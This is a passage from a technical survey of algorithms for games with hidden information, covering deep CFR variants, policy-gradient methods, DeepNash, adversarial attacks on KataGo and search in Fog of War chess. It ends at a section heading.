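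In full limit hold'em, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also beat a CFR strategy with 3.3 million groups by 6, but lost by 6 to one with 33 million groups and by 11 to one with 330 million. The largest was about the size of the one that the program Polaris used against professionals in 2007. Deep CFR therefore came close to matching strategies that relied on decades of poker-specific engineering, but it did not match the best of them.

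Brown and colleagues also proved that, with enough memory and iterations, each player's average regret is very likely to be at most about

4 × |I| × √(|A| × Δ × ε)

where |I| is the number of the player's information sets, |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them, Δ is the range of payoffs, and ε is how much the network's prediction error exceeds the smallest possible error. More iterations can't reduce this limit, but a better network can. Since the formula multiplies the error by the number of information sets, in flop hold'em it says nothing useful about actual strength.

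### ESCHER cuts the noise

External sampling requires a simulator that can return to earlier points in the game, and it needs a lot of computation when there are many actions. Outcome sampling avoids both problems by playing out a single game at a time, but it divides each result by the probability of sampling that sequence of actions. In a long game that probability is tiny, so a few samples produce enormous regrets and the rest produce zeros, and networks learn poorly from such data. DREAM (2020) reduced the problem with a learned estimate of each position's value but still divided by these probabilities.

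*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removed the division by training a network to estimate the value of each action at a full history, including the cards or pieces that the player can't see. The regret of an action is its estimated value minus the value of the current strategy. This doesn't cause strategy fusion, because the values assume that both players follow their current strategies, which can't use the hidden information.

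The program also chooses the learning player's moves from a fixed rule, such as picking every legal move equally often. It therefore visits some information sets more often than others, but the learning player's contribution to this bias never changes. That contribution multiplies all the regrets at an information set by the same constant, which does not affect the strategy because regret matching gives the same probabilities whether the regrets are 3 and 1 or 30 and 10.

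In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks, the variance of the estimated regrets was 0.26 for ESCHER and 46 million for DREAM. In Dark Hex on a five-by-five board, the variances were 0.13 and 530 million, respectively. Versions of ESCHER with only one of the two changes had much higher variance than the full method and played worse.

In dark chess, also called Fog of War chess, ESCHER won over 90% of its games against DREAM and NFSP. This is limited evidence of its strength, because neither opponent played better than random. Moving at random is a poor way to explore a long game, since it rarely leads to the situations that good players face.

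### Deep discounted and predictive CFR

Deep CFR approximates the original CFR or linear CFR, both of which add up weighted regrets. The faster variants reset negative totals to zero after every iteration, so each new total depends on the previous one and can't be computed by averaging stored regrets. Xu and colleagues solved this by training each new network on the previous network's estimates, with negative values raised to zero and the rest discounted, plus the regrets measured in the latest games. The program can then clear its memory of regrets after every iteration.

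It also trains on advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. An advantage is how much better an action is than the current strategy once the player is in a given situation. Counterfactual regrets also include the chance of reaching that situation. This chance can differ between information sets by many orders of magnitude, which makes the regrets hard for a network to fit. The predictive version adds a network that estimates the next iteration's advantages. Both versions use a value network like DREAM's to reduce noise.

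The new methods reached low exploitability faster than DREAM and a single-game version of Deep CFR in most of the eight small games tested. In flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues had each program play 20,000 hands against five opponents that followed fixed rules.

| Method | Average win (chips per hand) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep CFR, one game per sample** | −7.8 | 1.4 |
| **DREAM** | −2.0 | 3.1 |
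| **Deep discounted CFR** | +11.6 | 1.2 |
| **Deep predictive discounted CFR** | +11.3 | 0.9 |

Prediction made no difference here, which fits the finding that it does little for tabular CFR in poker. The opponents didn't look for weaknesses, so the table measures how well the programs do against crude play, not how exploitable they are. The comparison also left out ESCHER and the stronger policy-gradient methods described below.

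### A magnet that stops the cycling

The second route keeps ordinary self-play but penalises a player for moving away from a reference strategy, or magnet. At each information set, the player chooses the strategy π that maximises

[sum over a of π(a) × q(a)] − α × [sum over a of π(a) × log(π(a) / ρ(a))]

where ρ is the magnet and α is the strength of the penalty. The second sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when π equals ρ and grows as they separate. The best choice gives each action a probability proportional to ρ(a) × e^(q(a)/α). With a weak penalty the player nearly always picks the best action, and with a strong one it stays near the magnet.

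The penalty gives the game a single equilibrium that learning can spiral into, but it differs from the original game's equilibrium. In the double-scissors game, with a magnet of equal thirds and α = 0.5, the new equilibrium is 44% rock, 33% paper and 23% scissors, which an opponent can beat by an average of 0.12 points a round.

A program can fix this by letting the strategy settle, making it the new magnet, and starting again. If the magnet is already an equilibrium of the original game, a player who stays at it incurs no penalty and has no reason to leave, so the process stops. The table shows five such stages in the double-scissors game, all with α = 0.5.

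| Stage | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting magnet** | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 |
| **1** | 43.9% | 33.4% | 22.7% | 0.120 |
| **2** | 43.3% | 38.1% | 18.6% | 0.062 |
| **3** | 40.6% | 40.7% | 18.7% | 0.032 |
| **4** | 39.5% | 40.8% | 19.7% | 0.026 |
| **5** | 39.6% | 40.2% | 20.2% | 0.012 |

No averaging is necessary, because the latest strategy is the one that converges.

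### DeepNash

This staged procedure is called regularised Nash dynamics, and DeepMind used it for the Stratego program DeepNash. Julien Perolat, Bart De Vylder and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. DeepNash builds the penalty into the rewards. When a player strays from the magnet, its reward falls and its opponent's rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. A network learns from self-play in this altered game for a long time, the resulting strategy becomes the next magnet, and training continues. After training, the program discards moves with very low probabilities, which are mostly leftover errors.

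DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, won 42 of them, and reached third place in the site's all-time rankings. With only 50 games, its true winning rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The games also don't show how it would have done against opponents who could study it for weeks.

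DeepNash's training used 768 TPU nodes (computers built around Google's AI chips) to update the network and 256 more to play about 5.5 billion games. The 2025 program Ataraxos, which adds search, overtook DeepNash at a small fraction of the cost.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Samuel Sokota and colleagues found a simpler rule, magnetic mirror descent, which applies both penalties in a single step. As Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, present it, the next strategy is the π that maximises

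[average of q(a) under π] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ)

where πₜ is the current strategy and η is the step size. The middle term pulls towards the magnet, and the last keeps each step small. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0 and η = 1, this is the update that swung ever more widely in the double-scissors game. With α = 0.5 and a magnet of equal thirds, the same update spirals inward to the 44/33/23 mixture, and the remaining distance shrinks by about a tenth with each step.

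The same rule also works without an opponent. The action values then don't shift in response to the player's strategy, so the rule settles on the best action if α is zero or falls towards zero. A magnet of equal probabilities acts like the "entropy bonus" that single-agent learning programs already use to keep exploring. With an opponent and a fixed α, the rule's target is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Lowering α over time or moving the magnet brings the strategy closer to a Nash equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues found the rule competitive with CFR in games small enough to store the strategy in a table.

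### Do generic methods do just as well?

Magnetic mirror descent closely resembles proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training systems from robots to language models. PPO raises a move's probability when the result is better than a second network, the critic, estimated, and lowers it when the result is worse. It limits how far one update can change a probability, and it usually includes an entropy bonus. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in hidden-information games only because researchers had tuned it badly, in particular by tending to use the small entropy bonuses that suit single-agent problems.

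To test this, they wrote fast code to measure exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with the opponent's moves hidden. They compared seven methods:

- **Generic policy-gradient methods:** PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent.
- **Methods from game theory:** NFSP, ESCHER, the DeepNash method, and PSRO, which repeatedly trains new strategies to beat a mixture of old ones.

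The researchers tested 50 random settings of each method in each game, with three training runs per setting. They then ran the best five settings ten more times with new random seeds, to avoid picking one that had done well by luck. The experiments took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours.

The three generic methods did best, with about equal results. The DeepNash method and NFSP sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO did well only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. Matches between the programs gave a similar ranking.

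I think this is strong evidence that the specialised methods aren't necessary for games of this size, but weaker evidence that they are inferior. Each run lasted only 10 million steps, while DeepNash trained on billions of games, and the researchers saw signs that every method would keep improving. ESCHER was the only CFR-based method tested, so the results don't cover deep discounted CFR. Four of the five games are also very similar. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and say they haven't shown their hypothesis to be true.

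### A proof that policy gradients converge

Good results in five games don't rule out cycling in others. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches an equilibrium of the penalised game. "Best-iterate" means that at least one of the strategies produced during training is close to equilibrium, though not necessarily the last.

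Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved that the last strategy converges too, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. This is hard to prove because the probabilities of early actions multiply those of later ones in a player's expected winnings, so a learner that improves its strategy in small steps might get stuck at one that is only locally best. But against a fixed opponent, expected winnings are a linear function of the probabilities of whole sequences of the player's own actions. If the player keeps some chance of reaching every information set, it can convert smoothly between action probabilities and sequence probabilities. A strategy that no small change can improve is then the best strategy against that opponent.

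The proof requires several conditions:

- The game has two players and is zero-sum, and players remember everything they have seen and done.
- The strategy has a separate parameter for every action at every information set.
- Every action keeps a minimum probability. In a fixed share of games, each player also picks one of their information sets at random and plays the actions that lead there.
- Each player pays a penalty for unbalanced strategies, weighted by how likely play is to reach each information set.
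- The players update in turn, with one learning faster than the other.

The number of steps grows with a power of 2^D, where D is the length of the game. For a game of 100 moves, 2^D is about 10³⁰, so the proof gives no practical assurance at that length. The usual training programs also don't meet the proof's conditions. PPO has no rule for visiting random information sets, and its players usually learn simultaneously at the same speed. Kalogiannis and Farina tested one of their methods on four small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, where it compared well with CFR and magnetic mirror descent.

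### Noise that doesn't fade

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found a reason why PPO learns inefficiently in games with hidden information. PPO judges a move partly by what happens later in the game, including the players' random choices. This randomness fades in open games and single-agent tasks as the program settles on the best moves, but in games with hidden information, good players keep randomising.

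Matching pennies is an example of this effect. Suppose the first player shows heads, and the second player, without seeing that choice, shows heads or tails with equal probability. Heads and tails are then both worth exactly zero to the first player. But a program that scores the move by what happened next may record +1 in one game and −1 in another, even if its critic gives the true value of every position.

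Their method, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), uses a critic that values each possible action and averages over possible future moves, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying on the moves that were played. Like ESCHER's value network, the critic is given the hidden information during training. If the critic is accurate enough, the resulting estimates have a provably smaller error than PPO's. In three of the mid-sized games from the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, with about 5% more computation.

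VRPO also beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program for the three-player Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, by an average of 0.152 points a game after 55 hours of training on four graphics cards. In no-limit hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands against Slumbot. The researchers don't call this win decisive, but it is impressive for a program that doesn't search, since most strong no-limit programs before it relied on search or on a short list of bet sizes.

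### Generals.io

The online strategy game Generals.io has been used to test how far plain PPO can go. Two players spread armies across a grid, and each tries to capture the other's general. They see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and a game can last a thousand moves. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes two attempts.

The first program learned from 16,320 games between strong humans, then improved through self-play on a simulator that ran about 3,500 moves a second. It developed an all-out attacking style that good defenders could beat. Straka added rewards for holding more land, armies and castles, and had the program play against a small pool of its earlier versions. The program reached the top 25 in the public rankings but won only about 10% of its games against the best humans.

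For the second attempt, Straka rebuilt the simulator to run on graphics cards at about 50 million moves a second. Straka and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that they could then drop the human games, the extra rewards and the pool of opponents. The program trained from scratch for seven days on four graphics cards, learning only from wins and losses. It used PPO with an entropy bonus that shrank during training.

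The program won 815 of its first thousand ranked games and reached first place among both humans and programs. Against the two highest-ranked humans it won 199 games and lost 70. Both knew they were playing a program and could look for weaknesses, so these roughly 270 games are better evidence than DeepNash's 50 games. It may still have weaknesses they didn't find. Others soon built on the published code, and the program had slipped to second place by the time Straka wrote about it.

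Straka justifies using PPO partly by saying that magnetic mirror descent provably converges in such games, but Kalogiannis and Farina list magnetic mirror descent as having no such proof. Both statements have some basis. Sokota and colleagues proved convergence for a version that updates a player's whole strategy at once, but not for the version that resembles PPO, which learns from ordinary action values at each information set.

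### What survives without search

These programs don't need a list of hidden states, a public belief state or rules for looking ahead. During a game, they make each decision with one pass through a network whose input is limited to what the player has seen. During training, the critics in ESCHER and VRPO also receive the hidden information.

Without search, the program can't think longer about a hard position. If training rarely covered a situation, the network has to guess from similar ones, and nothing corrects the guess during play. The network must also learn on its own to infer what the opponent is likely to hold. In Straka's program, part of the network had learned to point to the square where the enemy general was probably hiding, often within a handful of moves.

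Like CFR, these methods aim at an equilibrium, so they make no assumption about how a future opponent will play. Their guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, and most no longer hold when a neural network replaces the table.

| Method | Proved with a table | Proved with networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep CFR** | The average strategy converges to equilibrium | Average regret stays below a limit set by the network's error |
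| **ESCHER** | The average strategy converges to equilibrium if the values are exact | A limit that covers errors in the values, but not in the regret network |
| **Regularised Nash dynamics** | The latest strategy converges as the magnet moves, if every calculation is exact | Nothing |
| **Penalised policy gradients** | The latest strategy approaches equilibrium under Kalogiannis and Farina's conditions | Nothing |
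| **PPO and VRPO** | Nothing for the versions in use | Nothing |

The methods with the best results therefore have the weakest guarantees. For games with up to tens of millions of information sets, researchers can make up for this by measuring exploitability directly. In Stratego, Generals.io and no-limit hold'em they can't, so the evidence comes from matches and from opponents trained to find weaknesses.

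## 2022 to 2026: opponents trained to defeat a fixed program

A program can beat strong players and still be easy to exploit, because those players may not be looking for its particular weaknesses. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, card-game programs that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so some of that gap may be luck.

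Training an opponent to beat one program is easier than finding an equilibrium, because researchers freeze the program. The opponent can then treat the program's moves as chance events, like dice rolls. Each of the opponent's strategies has a fixed expected payoff, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best reply without cycling between strategies.

On average, the trained opponent can't win more than a true best response would, so its average winnings over both seats are a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If an adversary plays each colour equally often and wins a share w of its games, then

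exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

If an opponent wins 97% of its games against a program, the program's exploitability is at least 0.94, where 1 means losing every game. A win rate of 50% or less gives no useful bound, because exploitability is never below zero.

The bound also requires the adversary to reach its winning positions through play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that trains no adversary and instead looks for situations a program handles badly. Such a situation adds to exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about.

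### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, which researchers later used to test DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games. It requires no training, but it needs the program's action probabilities for every hand the program could hold.

1. The tester starts by treating all of the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it.
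2. For each possible bet, it works out how often the program would fold, and how often the tester would win against the hands that don't fold.
3. It picks the action with the highest average winnings, assuming that nobody bets again.

Suppose the pot holds P chips, the tester bets a chips, and the program folds with probability f. If the tester beats the remaining hands with probability w, the bet earns on average

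f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a]

With a pot of 100, a bet of 100, f = 0.6 and w = 0.2, the bet earns 44 chips on average. If the tester would win 30% of the time without betting, checking earns 30 on average, so the tester bluffs.

Local best response often bets too early because it looks only one action ahead. Against a program that calls every bet, a perfect opponent waits for all the shared cards, goes all-in with the better hands, and wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start and 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round to bet. The table shows the same effect against serious programs, with winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last program treats every hand separately but considers only one bet size besides all-in.

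| Program | Tester only folds or calls | 56 bet sizes from the first round | 56 bet sizes from the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2014** | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| **Slumbot 2016** | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| **Act1 2016** | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| **No grouping of hands** | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Always folding would cost 750. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the 2016 competition, but the tester won more from Slumbot.

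The program that doesn't group hands lost because it rounds unfamiliar bets, but grouping hurt the competition programs more than rounding did. The tester won 4,789 from Hyperborean 2014 using only the bet sizes in that program's own simplified game, so rounding did not contribute to that loss.

A loss by the tester is much less informative than a win. Against the program without grouped hands, it lost 536 when it kept to that program's bet sizes, although an exact best response using the same sizes would have won 90. Its losses to DeepStack therefore don't rule out a weakness in DeepStack, even though Moravčík and colleagues tried four settings, including one aimed at the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its value networks.

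### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with AlphaZero's training loop. Their search samples the hidden cards with the probabilities that the fixed strategy implies and uses that strategy to choose the opponent's moves. In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, where they could check the answer, the version with neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability.

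The method takes 150 seconds in Leduc hold'em, where an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, so it makes sense only in games too large for exact methods. It also needs a list of every possible hidden state, which rules out Stratego.

A trained adversary can also fail against a program that has weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style chess program and attacked versions from different points in its training. The adversary beat an early version but not the later ones. The researchers think it never won a game against those during training, and so had nothing to learn from. But the program had weaknesses, because it couldn't beat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish.

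*NashDreamer* (2026) checks for this kind of failure. The researchers train ten adversaries with PPO and keep the best result, which gives the tightest lower bound. They also flag any adversary that does worse against the program than a copy of the program would, since that shows training missed a stronger opponent.

Other researchers use the fixed opponent to speed up search during play. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains that if the opponent's strategy is known, one backward pass through the search tree finds the best reply, without repeated CFR iterations. The search can also start from only the histories that the player considers possible, instead of all those consistent with the public record.

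In chess and Go, exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. The amount of training an opponent needs to find the winning line is therefore a more useful measure.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo's strongest network, which had taken more than 15,000 GPU days to train (a GPU day is one graphics card running for a day). They could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

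The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo's frozen network. Its tree search chose its own moves in the usual way but took KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's network, as if KataGo didn't search. Simulating KataGo's search would have multiplied the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines. An untrained adversary loses nearly every game, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

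The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 GPU days of training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Human players would agree to remove the adversary's stranded stones before counting, but the computer rules KataGo trained on leave them on the board, so KataGo loses the points around them. Timbers and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness in their AlphaZero-style Go program. Their adversary won 90% of games when the program played without search, and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

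Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another. This took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. The table shows its results against KataGo with search but without the passing rule.

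| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **4,096** | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| **1 million** | 82% | 50 |
| **10 million** | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary wins with what the researchers call a cyclic attack. It builds a group of stones, KataGo surrounds that group with a ring, and the adversary then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs.

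People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games without computer help against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack also works on other programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Without further training, the computer adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players have beaten both with the same idea.

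### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

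In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions of this defence and two alternatives. They trained new adversaries against each, usually starting from older ones.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack positions in training, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Attack positions in training, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
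| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 512 | 81% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Transformer network** | 65,536 | 78% |

According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary in the first row also won 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. More search has reduced KataGo's weakness but hasn't removed it.

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in a new way. It won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. It gets KataGo to give away two stones that KataGo then needs to recapture, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. The mistake is surprising because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

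In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. But a new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 positions. It won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence made attacks harder. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

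The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board in small patches, which its developer had suggested might cause errors in evaluating large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it examined 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary still beat it 78% of the time using a cyclic attack. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer examined 512 positions per move.

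A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work, noted that both the transformer attack and the one that beat the nine-round defence were still attacks on cyclic groups. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the networks don't seem to learn the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see the positions that would correct its mistake. They suggest that DeepNash's training method, or one that trains against a varied population of opponents, might find and fix the weakness, but they didn't test either.

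KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin began the second game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and won by 4.5 after trying to protect that lead (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). He had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Pelrine, by contrast, had won after giving KataGo nine stones.

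### Imperfect evaluation and unmeasured exploitability

KataGo loses because its network misjudges some positions and its search usually doesn't look far enough ahead to correct the mistake. This is partly because the search uses the same network to predict the opponent's moves. Hidden information plays no part in these defeats.

A program that uses CFR to approach equilibrium can also be defeated if it solves only a simplified game, as the losses of the competition poker programs show.

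The strongest evidence that a program is safe is an exact measurement of its exploitability, which researchers have for Cepheus in limit hold'em. In no-limit hold'em and Go, they have only lower bounds, which can prove that a program is weak but not that it is safe. For the Stratego program Ataraxos, part of the evidence comes from a human champion who tried to find its weaknesses.

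## 2021 to 2026: search in Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess, or dark chess, is chess in which each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, so someone who misses an attack on their king can lose on the next move. Players always know which of their own moves are legal, so if an unseen piece blocks a pawn, the pawn's owner learns that something is there but not what it is.

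*Fog of War Chess* (Stannat, 2026) credits Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted with inventing the game in 1989. It has become the most popular form of chess with hidden information, with 19,150 active players on chess.com in April 2025. Stannat proved that, unlike in ordinary chess, a king and rook can't always force a win against a lone king, though a king and queen still can.

Good players of Fog of War chess have to randomise, because the game has no cards or dice and an opponent who could predict every move would know where all the pieces were. In poker, by contrast, a player's cards stay secret even from an opponent who knows the player's strategy. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example from the second move. After White advances the c-pawn two squares and Black replies with the d-pawn, White can win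 almost a pawn on average by usually bringing out a knight and occasionally attacking the king with the queen. Black can't see which White has done, and no reply guards against both the attack on the king and the threat to the pawn.

The program Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player. It searches during play, as the poker programs do, but it needed a new way to choose which positions to search from.

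### Why poker-style search fails

A safe subgame has to contain the whole common-knowledge set, which is the smallest set of histories that both players know contains the true one, with each also knowing that the other knows this, and so on. This set has at most 1,326 × 1,225 histories (about 1.6 million) in heads-up hold'em, but it can have more than 10¹⁸ in Fog of War chess.

For example, suppose both players advance all eight pawns two squares without any captures. The pawns now block each other, and each player can rearrange the other eight pieces unseen on the three rows behind them. Each bishop can stand on 12 squares, and the other six pieces can be placed on the remaining 22 squares in about 13 million ways. That gives 12 × 12 × 13 million, or about 2 × 10⁹, arrangements for one player and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for both. Players normally try to see more than this, so the sets in real games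 are usually much smaller.

A common-knowledge set can also link largely unrelated positions. Suppose White opens by moving the pawn on the a-file, at one edge of the board, and Black replies by moving the pawn on the same file. Neither can see the other's move.

1. White has to allow that Black moved the h-pawn, at the other edge.
2. If Black had moved the h-pawn, Black would have to allow that White had moved the h-pawn too.
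3. White therefore can't rule out that Black is considering a position in which both h-pawns have moved.

Each player knows that this is not the real position, yet it belongs to the common-knowledge set. Longer chains can link positions that differ more. Zhang and Sandholm compare two positions after two moves by each player, one where White has brought out both knights and one where Black has brought out the queen. A computer search found that the shortest chain between them has nine steps.

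It may be impossible to check quickly whether such a chain exists. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) proved that, unless P = NP, finding even one history that fits the public record is intractable in some games. In the paper's example, player 1 secretly sets a list of true-or-false values, and the game announces random logical statements that the list satisfies. Finding a history that fits means solving a standard hard problem in logic. This is a worst case, and poker avoids it because a program can list the possible hands.

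### Leaving out distant positions

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) divides subgame solving into two main approaches. One considers every history that fits the public record, while the other, knowledge-limited subgame solving, considers only some of them. Zhang and Sandholm introduced the second approach in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) and illustrated it with a numbers game.

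Chance picks a number n from 1 to 100. Player 1 learns n/2, rounded down, and player 2 learns (n + 1)/2, rounded down. They then play matching pennies for stakes that depend on n. If n is 50, player 1 learns 25 and knows that n is 50 or 51. Player 2 also learns 25 but knows that n is 49 or 50. If n were 51, player 2 would know that n was 51 or 52. The same reasoning extends in both directions, so the common-knowledge set contains all 100 numbers.

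The table shows what player 1 does with each number under the three methods.

| Numbers | All common knowledge | Knowledge-limited | Unfrozen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 and 51, which player 1 considers possible** | Re-optimises its strategy | Re-optimises its strategy | Re-optimises its strategy |
| **49 and 52, which player 2 might consider possible** | Re-optimises its strategy | Keeps its earlier strategy | Re-optimises its strategy |
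| **The other 96** | Re-optimises its strategy | Drops them | Drops them |

Player 1 knows that n isn't 49, but 49 still matters because player 2 may have to make the same choice for 49 and 50. The original method freezes player 1's strategy at 49, so the program can replace 49 with a fixed payoff for each of player 2's choices. This keeps the tree small.

Obscuro uses the unfrozen version, which matters for bluffing. In one of its games, White's bishop captured on a square that White knew was defended. Black didn't know whether White's queen was backing up the bishop, so recapturing would have meant risking Black's own queen. To find such a bluff, White has to consider positions that only Black thinks possible. The 2021 program lost track of these positions beyond the edge of its search, so it could find only short bluffs.

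### Why the method is not safe

In the numbers game, player 1's best strategy at 49 also depends on 48, because player 1 couldn't tell those two numbers apart. Player 2's choice at 48 depends on 47, and so on. Dropping the distant numbers removes these dependencies. If n were 49, player 1 would solve a different tree and might not play the strategy it had worked out for 49 when n was 50. The opponent in the calculation would then be responding to a strategy that player 1 doesn't use.

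Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 paper gives an example in which the frozen version fails badly. Chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and tells only player 1. The players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins if they match. Player 1's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which is nearly perfect. At each number, a knowledge-limited search treats the strategy at the other 99 as fixed. Always choosing tails at that number alone would lower the overall share of heads to 51.5%, which is closer to an even split. The search does this at every number, so player 1 always chooses tails, and player 2 can win every time by doing the same. The unfrozen version would keep all 100 numbers in this game, but it can still fail when the chain is longer.

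They found three ways to restore some safety:

- The program can save each refined strategy for later games and play the current one with the old blueprint. This never increases exploitability.
- It can refine its strategy only at some information sets, chosen so that the opponent never has to choose for two of them at once.
- If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, no equilibrium strategy can beat the refined strategy. An opponent has to leave equilibrium to exploit it, and so risks being exploited in turn.

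They also tested the frozen method on ten small games, starting from deliberately weakened blueprints. It lowered exploitability in nine, for example from 0.181 to 0.125 in a version of Liar's Dice. In the tenth, the numbers game, exploitability rose from 0.0013 to 0.0098. The largest game had about 51,000 histories, so these results are encouraging but weak evidence about Fog of War chess.

In *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (2023), Liu, Fu and colleagues later developed a provably safe version of the method. Zhang and Sandholm decided against it for Obscuro because it keeps the new strategy close to the blueprint, and Obscuro's only blueprint, what remains of its search from the previous move, is often poor. The safe version also drops every position that the player knows is not the real one, including those needed for long bluffs.

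A magnet offers another kind of protection by limiting how far a search can move from a good strategy, though exploitability in the whole game can still rise. Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the magnet's exploitability in the subgame is ε and the penalty has strength α, the KL divergences of the two players' new strategies from the magnet add up to at most ε/α. This holds whether or not the search drops distant histories.

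### How Obscuro chooses a move

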